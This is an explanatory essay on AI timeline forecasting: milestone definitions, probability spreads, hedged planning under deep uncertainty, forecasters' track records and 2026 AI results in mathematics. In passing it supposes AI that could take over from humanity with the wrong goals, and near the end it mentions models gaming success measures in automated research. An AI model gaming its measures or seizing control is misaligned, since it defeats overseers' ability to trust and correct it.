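# Expecting human-level AI soon while planning for a range of dates

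## What a forecast of human-level AI says, and what a hedged plan is

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as capable people. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Several large companies are trying to build it, and many well-informed people expect it within years or a couple of decades, though nobody understands intelligence well enough to predict the date. A "timeline" is a forecast of when a particular AI milestone will arrive. Timelines are useful to governments, research funders and people choosing careers because some kinds of preparation take a few months and others take a decade.

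Someone can expect human-level AI soon and still plan for a wide range of dates without contradiction. A forecast gives the likelihood of each date, while a plan also depends on how bad it would be to be unready for it. A fairly unlikely date can matter a great deal if being unready for it would be a disaster.

### The milestones and their blurred edges

"AGI" has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Small changes in wording can change a forecast substantially. The report cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers two similar-sounding questions. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming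 humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, prefers the term "human-level AI" to "AGI" because its vagueness is obvious. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), an essay in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, she welcomes the questions the term raises, such as "human-level at what?", as long as nobody uses them to deny that AI systems keep getting more capable.

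Unlike "human-level AI", which refers to an ability, "transformative AI" refers to an effect on the world. Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), defined it roughly as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), gives more concrete markers, such as AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before the world changes that much, and any that do so later will probably face serious disruption. The markers need not all be reached at the same time, though. AI might double the rate of technological progress years before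 it made half of all people unemployable.

People who think AI will speed up its own development care about a narrower milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is, roughly, AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast it separately from what they call top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Top-expert-dominating AI is a higher bar than human-level AI as most people use the term, since an AI could match a capable accountant without matching the world's top accountants.

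None of these milestones has a precise boundary. Ord compares them to a cloud on a mountain that hikers are climbing. The haze thickens so gradually that the hikers cannot tell when they entered the cloud, but some hours later they all agree that they are above it. The idea of being inside the cloud was still useful because it led them to rope themselves together. It helped most when they were planning the route on the ground, and least in the haze itself. Some people think AI has already reached the haze or gone past it. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered the title's question in the subtitle: "The evidence is clear". Ord sets the bar higher but agrees that the point is now debatable.

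For planning, a vague milestone that tracks what people care about may well be better than a precise one that doesn't. Forecasters have often asked, for example, when AI will be able to replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs. That question is more precise, but the answer depends a good deal on the hardest 1% of those jobs, which hardly anyone's plans depend on and some of which may stay with people for legal reasons or because of personal trust.

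### How "short" and "long" changed their meaning

Commentators usually sort forecasters into those with short timelines and those with long ones. The meanings of "short" and "long" have shifted so much that readers of anything written before about 2023 have to translate them into dates.

Toner recalls that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with short timelines argued that extremely advanced AI had a real chance of arriving within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. Preparation might take just as long, they said, so it should begin at once. People with long timelines replied that nothing pointed to very advanced AI in the next 30 years or so, and that people should focus on the problems of existing systems, such as bias and surveillance. Even a modest claim needed a long defence then. Toner notes that Karnofsky wrote an 8,500-word post in 2016 to argue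 for a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

By 2025, people across the debate expected human-level AI sooner than they had before. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was saying that AI equivalent to a country full of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. According to Ord's summary of Toner, many of the staunchest defenders of long timelines had come down to 10 or 20 years. Forecasts that short had once been considered alarming.

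A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for Toner's essay objected that this had happened only among people in tech circles. The commenter wrote that when someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon take their jobs, they laughed and one answered "not in our lifetimes". One anecdote is weak evidence about physicists, and weaker evidence about everyone else, but it is a fair warning that opinions may have changed only in some groups. The change did reach beyond a few enthusiasts. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, the researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task became 13 years earlier between two rounds a year apart.

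### Reading a forecast as a spread of dates

A careful forecast of human-level AI is a probability distribution. It divides 100% among all the possible dates, including "never". On a graph of the forecast, the years run along the bottom and the height of the curve shows how likely each year is.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 is a useful example, partly because he is a leading figure in the short-timelines camp and so might be expected to give a narrow forecast. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. His forecast concerns AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord reports it, the probability curve peaks in 2028, which makes 2028 the mode, or single most likely year. Kokotajlo still thought such AI probably would not exist by then, giving it only a 27% chance.

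The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%, and Kokotajlo's was 2030. The 80% interval runs from the date by which the chance reaches 10% to the date by which it reaches 90%. Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, which leaves a 10% chance that the AI comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later or never.

The curve is lopsided because human-level AI cannot arrive earlier than today, while many obstacles could delay it. Statisticians call the stretched-out side a long right tail. Ord shows this tail by dividing the same forecast into US presidential terms. The last column below is a running total of the one before it.

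| Presidential term | Chance of arrival during it | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| All later terms | 24% | |

The first 28 percentage points fit into about three years. To climb from 76% to 90% takes from early 2037 until after 2050.

A single number can't convey a probability curve like this. Ord argues that if Kokotajlo had answered "four years", nearly everyone would have heard something like "between three and five". Ord imagines a sharp policymaker who, on understanding the curve, replies that human-level AI could be anywhere from next year to six presidential terms away, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range. Ord admits that this leaves out some of the information in the curve, but it is much closer than "four years".

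Mixing up the mode and the median causes trouble of its own. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, the group complained that several newspapers, the *Guardian* among them, had set its old likeliest year against newer figures built from medians, and had written as though it had once been confident of 2027. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve alone the mode and the median are about two years apart, so a reporter who quoted first one and then the other could announce a two-year delay when the forecaster had not changed a single number. (Kokotajlo's dates have in fact moved since, and they have moved earlier, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and later Lifland and colleagues reported.)

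### What a plan adds to a forecast

The most likely term in the table is the next one, at 35%. Someone who planned only for that term would be unprepared for the 28% chance that human-level AI arrives sooner and the 37% chance that it arrives later or never. The same person could still accurately say that it will probably arrive by January 2033, since the forecast probability of that is 63%.

The neglected dates deserve attention because getting them wrong could be harmful. Ord describes a mayor who is told that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts find it credible that there will be no eruption, so the mayor carries on as if there won't be one. This is irresponsible, even though no eruption is the more likely outcome.

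If preparing costs *C* and would prevent harm *L* in an eruption, then a 0.2 probability of eruption means that preparing prevents an expected harm of 0.2 × *L*. On average, preparing is worthwhile whenever *C* is less than a fifth of *L*. An evacuation plan costs very little compared with the lives it could save, so it easily meets that condition. Permanently moving the whole town might not. The volcanologists can supply the 0.2, but the decision depends just as much on *C* and *L*, which their instruments can't measure.

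Ord uses the story to criticize officials who hear that AI timelines are uncertain and conclude that they may believe whichever date suits them. Ord thinks waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events are under way, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

Two people can share a forecast and reasonably act differently because they have different priorities, options and tolerance for risk. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts but weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. They also suggest that officials have so often ignored forecasts because knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening gives them little idea whether a particular action would change that chance. The mayor can't affect whether the volcano erupts,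 but the arrival of human-level AI depends partly on what governments and companies decide, which makes the planner's problem harder than the mayor's.

### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

The mayor also has the advantage of being given the 20% figure. People face ordinary risk when they know the odds or can work them out from a long record. An insurer, for example, doesn't know which houses will burn down next year but has a good idea how many will. There is no record of past arrivals of human-level AI from which to work out the odds.

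Specialists in long-range planning call the harder situation deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put on the important quantities, or how to value the possible outcomes. The DMDU Society, a professional association for people who work on such decisions, adds that these decisions often unfold over time, with each choice changing the situation for the next.

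Human-level AI fits the definition fairly clearly. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with the same workplace, training and evidence often disagree widely about how soon AGI will come and how dangerous it will be, so the disagreement about models and probabilities is not just a matter of some people being better informed. Reasonable people can also differ widely in their values, as the earlier example of the official and the venture capitalist shows.

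Kokotajlo's 28% is compatible with deep uncertainty because it summarises one person's judgement, and another careful forecaster could produce quite a different figure without making any mistake that Kokotajlo could point to. Ord still uses probabilities but spreads them widely, arguing that a narrow forecast would leave too little chance that equally well-informed people on the other side are right. RAND's researchers put less weight on the probabilities themselves. They recommend looking for "robust" policies, which hold up over a wide range of plausible futures, rather than the policy that is best for a single best estimate. They also recommend designing those policies from the start so that people can adjust them as they learn more.

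The two approaches can lead to different choices on a particular decision, but both lead to what might be called a hedged plan, one meant to do acceptably across all the credible arrival dates, including the less likely ones. Such a plan will usually do worse than one made for the year that turns out to be right. It also need not divide effort evenly across those dates. Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, still wants governments, academics and civil society to do more about the chance that it comes early, because the world would be least prepared then.

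## How far to trust the sense that it is coming soon

Many forecasts of human-level AI start with a feeling that it is close. The feeling may be right, but its strength is a poor guide to how far to trust it. A forecaster can judge it better by asking what it is based on and checking how well people with similar feelings have predicted AI before.

### The usual grounds

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, argues that the chance of reaching human-level AI in a given year is higher now than it was for most of the field's history. Nobody knows how much computing power it will take, so the possible amounts span a wide range. Developers have been increasing the computing power they use for AI about four times as fast as they did for most of that history, so they now cover more of the range each year.

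Suppose the computing power needed for human-level AI is equally likely to fall within any of the next ten tenfold increases. Each increase then has a 10% chance of being enough. If each increase takes two years, the chance is about 5% a year, compared with only 1.25% if each takes eight years. The yearly chance will therefore drop when shortages of money, chips or electricity slow the growth in computing power.

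Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, replies that the argument works only if developers are scaling up everything human-level AI needs. Benson-Tilsen thinks it also needs new ideas about intelligence, whose supply has grown much less than that of chips. Many of the field's new researchers scale up or vary existing methods, and adding people hardly speeds up research when one insight depends on another. Shulman also argues that with enough computing power, developers could eventually run a simulated evolution that produces intelligence on its own. Benson-Tilsen doubts this would happen soon, because a crude simulation would probably produce nothing interesting and a good one would itself need new ideas.

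Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, make a similar distinction between "grind" and "insight". People are fairly good at predicting how long a large amount of known work will take, but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. They argue that a forecast based on grind is acceptable only if the forecaster can show that grind is all that remains.

The reply refutes forecasts that take a date directly from a chart of computing power, but it is weaker than it used to be because AI now does some of the research. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. So companies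 may now be scaling up research effort along with chips. Faster gains on benchmarks don't show that AI is producing the fundamental ideas Benson-Tilsen has in mind, but they make it harder to assume that the supply of ideas will stay fixed.

A second reason people expect human-level AI soon is that they no longer see an obstacle. They have watched AI learn to do things it once couldn't, and conclude that human-level AI could arrive at any time. Benson-Tilsen answers that a bridge needs a design that works, and that failing to think of a reason it would collapse is no substitute. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that some things do succeed unless something stops them. Animal breeders, for example, got results for centuries with almost no idea what was going on inside the animals. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders start with animals that already work, while nobody has a working general intelligence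 to start from.

Whether that answer still holds depends on how much of general intelligence today's models already contain, and people who disagree about timelines often disagree about this. If the models contain most of it, developers are in something like the breeder's position and can go a long way by selection and adjustment. If the models lack something basic, more selection and adjustment won't supply it.

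Another, market-based version of the argument is that so many well-funded people are trying to build human-level AI that one of them will surely remove any remaining obstacle. Benson-Tilsen grants that this has some force, but it doesn't indicate how long that will take. It is a decent reason to expect human-level AI eventually. As a reason to think the work is nearly finished, it is circular, since everyone who accepts it can dismiss worries about missing ideas by assuming that somebody else will have them.

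The third ground is the claim that only one named ingredient is missing. Popular candidates include long-term memory, continual learning and self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. Self-play supplies endless practice at a rising level of difficulty, and it worked very well for the game-playing program AlphaZero. But Benson-Tilsen points out that the first working version of an idea is rarely the most powerful one. Children's play is also a kind of self-play, and it is far richer than a program's games against itself. A system reported to have the missing ingredient may therefore have only a weaker version of it.

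This is probably the most durable of Benson-Tilsen's replies, because it applies to any ingredient and needs no theory of intelligence. But an ingredient that isn't enough to reach human-level AI can still bring large gains for years. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028: training on large bodies of data, reinforcement learning, using more computing power on each answer, and software that turns models into agents. So far they have, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

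None of these replies shows that human-level AI is far off. Benson-Tilsen's own median estimate, around 2075, depends on a further judgement that important ideas are still missing.

### When an expert's hunch deserves trust

An experienced AI researcher may know more than any list of arguments captures, much as a good doctor can sense that a patient is in trouble before being able to say why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when people should trust such hunches. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in burning buildings without comparing options. Kahneman, by contrast, had interviewed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army and felt sure how each would turn out. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling certain.

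Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building usually shows some sign that it is about to collapse, and a fire commander soon learns whether the sign was reliable. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts at the other extreme, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that highly educated experts did no better at them than untrained newspaper readers.

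The expert's confidence is a poor guide to which kind of case this is. Confidence often comes from how well the evidence fits together, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make someone very confident. This is a risk for anyone who spends all day with people who expect human-level AI soon, or with people who think the idea is silly.

A person can also be skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail. Skill at AI forecasting seems to vary between tasks in the same way. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, come fairly close to meeting both conditions. Scores tend to follow trends, and forecasters learn within a year or so who was right.

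Forecasters of human-level AI, by contrast, have no past cases to learn from and will get feedback only once, if at all. A researcher who has predicted benchmarks well for five years has earned some trust about next year's benchmarks, but on the date of human-level AI they are closer to the young Kahneman assessing officer candidates, whose confidence in his predictions was a poor guide to their accuracy.

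### Fifty years of "about twenty years"

Armstrong and Sotala looked at what happens when people predict under those conditions. They started from a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, picked out the 95 that implied a date for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The favourite answer was that AI lay 16 to 25 years ahead. It accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the other 33, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. (They also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. It did poorly: only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.)

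Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was an error.

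Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years ahead. The samples are small, but the groups seem to differ. One likely reason is that people who already expect AGI soon choose to work on it, in which case the difference is weak evidence about who is right.

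Even after the correction, forecasts still disagree widely and still favor "about twenty years." An answer that stays the same for decades while the date it implies keeps moving probably isn't based very closely on the evidence. It can still be right, though. Someone who gave it in 2010 was predicting human-level AI for about 2030, which many careful forecasters now find quite reasonable.

Researchers have done better on narrower questions. In 2016 Grace surveyed 352 of them about 32 specific milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that overall they had got the pace of progress "just right".

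### The recent record

Nearly everyone has underestimated AI progress since early 2025, according to Todd, who compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. The general public underestimated it most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts came closer but also guessed low. The leaders of AI companies predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, and Todd suggests it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18.

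Todd's own forecasts, made in August 2025, were more aggressive than most. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for these misses. First, progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd was unsure whether the faster pace would last and often picked a number halfway between the new trend and the old one. Second, Todd misjudged how percentages grow. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to treat it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

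In three of the five formal forecasts Todd scored, the outcome fell within the stated range. The other two were much too slow. That is a small sample, and the two misses probably share a cause. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a milder picture from a larger sample. It analyses a survey in which 421 people, many of them fairly new to AI work, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

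| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

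These forecasters predicted FrontierMath scores well, but their forecasts were too high on one other benchmark and too low on two. They badly underestimated revenue, by nearly half, even though they were unusually bullish about AI. Revenue partly measures usefulness, so it is hard to dismiss the recent surprises as models just getting better at tests.

The forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low again. Several concern METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, up from about five, and by March Cotra had raised the guess to more than 100. The 95% confidence interval on the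 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. So even a good measure of progress becomes imprecise for the most capable models, which are the ones forecasters most want to measure.

Experts on a large forecasting panel had a similar experience that spring. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model at 3.1 hours.

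The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open problem in the class of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward) was about 2054. Experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were more optimistic, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

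In September 2026, an internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a version of the proof that a computer can check line by line. OpenAI had set the system to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Anthropic's Claude models, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

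In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used that hypothesis as an example of a problem for which nobody could predict a solution date, adding that its age suggested it would not be solved soon. It was solved 14 years later, which supports their main point that forecasts depending on insight need very wide error bars, on the early side as well as the late one.

### What the record can correct

The record is a good reason to shift near-term forecasts towards faster progress, especially forecasts based on long-run averages or on a general sense that things usually take longer than people think. Superforecasters had learned caution from geopolitics, where it serves them well. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, a group of them gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it got one that July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term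 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the same contest on 38 questions about AI and other risks. It found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate, so subject knowledge did not generally improve accuracy.

Forecasters should correct for underestimating AI progress only once. Todd did so at the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then. Someone who adopts the faster trend and then adds an allowance because "everyone underestimates AI" is counting the same evidence twice.

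Using this record to predict a date for human-level AI is much harder. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark results but still disagree about what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of two well-known forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Their timelines differ largely because Erdil thinks benchmark gains are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI than Lifland does.

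Suppose a forecaster in 2025 expected human-level AI in 20 years, with ten years for AI to master the benchmarks and then ten more to turn that mastery into dependable work of every kind. If benchmark scores rise twice as fast as expected, the first stage takes five years and the total falls to 15. Another forecaster might think that dependable work needs 20 years of separate progress, which began at the same time as the progress on benchmarks. That forecaster can accept every benchmark surprise of the past two years without changing the date.

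Some evidence suggests that the second stage is slow. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure those horizons directly. Even so, with a gap that large, test results could be impressive while progress on ordinary messy work is slow.

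Williams separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale, and argues that people who expect superintelligence soon have been right about direction. The track record supports this, and the burden of proof is now on anyone who still expects AI to stall. But it doesn't show whether superintelligence is three years away or thirty.

### Auditing an intuition

A forecaster who has a strong sense that human-level AI is coming soon, or that it isn't, can test it in an afternoon.

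1. Write down the milestone and the actual reasons for the feeling. If the main reason is that colleagues are confident, find out what their reasons are, and whether they all got them from the same place.
2. For each reason, name the assumption it depends on. For the inputs argument, it is that developers are scaling up everything that matters. For a missing ingredient, it is that the version people have built is the version the argument needs.
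3. Make some forecasts that will resolve within a year, with 80% intervals, and score them. Include at least one about AI in ordinary use, such as revenue or time saved at work. If well over a fifth of the results fall outside the intervals, the intervals are too narrow.
4. Check whether the forecast uses the recent trend or an older average, and whether it treats exponential growth as a straight line.
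5. Borrow the "premortem" that Kahneman and Klein recommend for project teams, who imagine that their plan has failed and spend two minutes writing down why. Imagine that it is 2045 and human-level AI still doesn't exist, and explain what happened. Then imagine that it arrived next year, and explain that too.
6. Write down now what would change the forecast, in both directions. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named AI solving a Millennium Prize problem as the time to panic, and complains that people now wave away each such milestone and promise to reconsider at the next. People who expect AI soon can play the same game by moving a missed date back a year at a time.

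## What is not understood about intelligence and how that widens the forecast

People who agree on what AI can do today still give dates for human-level AI decades apart, mostly because they disagree about what today's systems lack. Nobody has a theory of intelligence good enough to settle the disagreement. A forecaster who accepts this has to give some weight to several answers, which makes the combined forecast wider than most of the forecasts based on a single answer.

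### What might be missing

Human-level AI may require only scale, meaning more computing power and more data for today's kind of model. The date would then depend on how long developers can keep increasing both. Ord doubts that the recent growth can last. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he pointed out that companies got some of their computing power by redirecting existing chips, which they can't keep doing, and that another year's books and papers add little to the text they already have. So if scale is enough, human-level AI should arrive fairly soon. If it hasn't come by the early or mid-2030s, Ord thinks that may be a sign that it needs conceptual breakthroughs.

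Benson-Tilsen suspects that AI still needs new ideas as big as probability distributions or gradient descent (the method of training a model through many small corrections). Nobody knows how many more it needs. In 2023 Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance over the 45 or so years after that, with a median around 2075. Benson-Tilsen called these numbers rough, and they refer to a demanding milestone, AI that could change the world as thoroughly as humanity has, and in the same way, by working out how to work things out. Benson-Tilsen also made these estimates before AI had proved anything that mathematicians cared about.

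The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to supply whatever is missing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then make so much progress in a single year that by 2030 AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that this was at least most of a decade away.

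Forecasters call runaway AI progress an intelligence explosion. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports two estimates of the chance that such an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil puts it at about 20%, with a median date of 2040 for full automation.

AI may also master tasks that a computer can score but stall on many others. Developers achieved their recent large gains in mathematics and programming by having a model attempt a problem many times, checking each answer automatically and reinforcing what worked. Ord notes that an AI learning to run a café this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant new graduate, able to get an entry-level job anywhere but not ready to run Apple. Thousands of copies could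 pool their experience, but to learn from a full business cycle, they would still have to live through it. Ord guesses that such a system would take between six months and 20 years to become capable of senior work, depending on the job. If it appeared in 2030, it might not be able to do the jobs that take longest to learn until 2050.

More than one of these answers can be right. For example, AI could need new ideas, help find them, and still lack experience. Ord gives some weight to all of the answers, and his 80% interval for transformative AI runs from about three years to more than a century.

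### Whether AI can find new ideas

Mathematical results from 2026 make it hard to maintain the common sceptical claim that AI can only rearrange what people already know. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of dots on a page can lie exactly one unit apart. Ord, who is not enthusiastic about short timelines, credits it with connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. Benson-Tilsen granted in 2023 that language models could combine concepts in new ways, but thought they could do so only within a much narrower range than people can. That range now looks much larger, at least in mathematics.

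The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, is an even better test because mathematicians had said beforehand what a proof would take. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof that Alpöge made with Claude and released in November is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it and two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

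It is less clear who had the ideas. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes steering the work first towards easier mathematics and then towards two ideas that looked as if they could be combined. Claude supplied a key step towards the end. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a number theorist who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge's attempts to write it out in ordinary form ran to more than 250,000 pages. Until people understand the argument, nobody can say how much of it is new concepts and how much is recombination of existing ideas on a scale no person could manage.

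The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI can contribute new ideas alongside an expert, but weaker evidence that it can do so alone. Other results add to the evidence that it can work alone. Torres notes that OpenAI got most of the hundreds of results it released in October from a single prompt each.

AI has done all this on questions that people had already asked. In the August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that choosing the question can be half the work or more. The number of possible mathematical statements grows exponentially with their length, so a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but had to go through them in order, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out.

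Ord also measures the value of a question by its information content. If it takes 500 bits to write down a theorem, the question "is this true?" contains at least 499 of them, and the answer supplies at most one. But this count leaves out the proof, so it doesn't show that asking the question was harder than answering it.

Ord thinks the most important advances came from people who opened new fields. Someone could have explained the geometry of curved spaces to Euclid in an afternoon, yet mathematicians took another two thousand years to think of it. Ord finds very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this kind of work, partly because nobody has a good benchmark for it. Without one, developers also have no good way to reward a model for doing it. A new field may take generations to prove its worth. In June Patel discussed this problem with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown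 mathematics videos, including how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century, which is too slow for any company to use as feedback in training a model.

Many mathematicians expect a smaller obstacle. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon be "robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics". Ord doesn't rule this out, and says that AI may very quickly take over asking questions.

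### From mathematics to AI research

Patel draws the opposite conclusion from Ord's argument. If AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or open new fields, then the skills it already has can accomplish a great deal. Patel argues that they should accomplish even more in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mainly want to know what works. Testing thousands of small changes to a training method could be enormously valuable, even though working through thousands of minor conjectures would not add much to mathematics.

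Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them had already noticed that attention, its central component, was useful. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have assembled it two years earlier. The transformer is a fair example of an important advance that needed persistence more than genius, but hindsight makes such advances look easier than they were, and the next one may not resemble it.

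Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is choosing a measure of success that a model can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, offers several candidates: how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that improvements tend to carry over to other tasks. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images.

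The reply is convincing for predicting text, which developers already measure and which has brought broad gains. It is less convincing for the video games, because a company that selected hard for learning new games might get a system that was good only at games. Patel concedes that even the best models are still narrow, since GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit Patel's videos. But Patel expects one year of automated research to bring as large a jump as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-6. AI would then be about as generally capable as people and on course to overtake them at everything soon afterwards.

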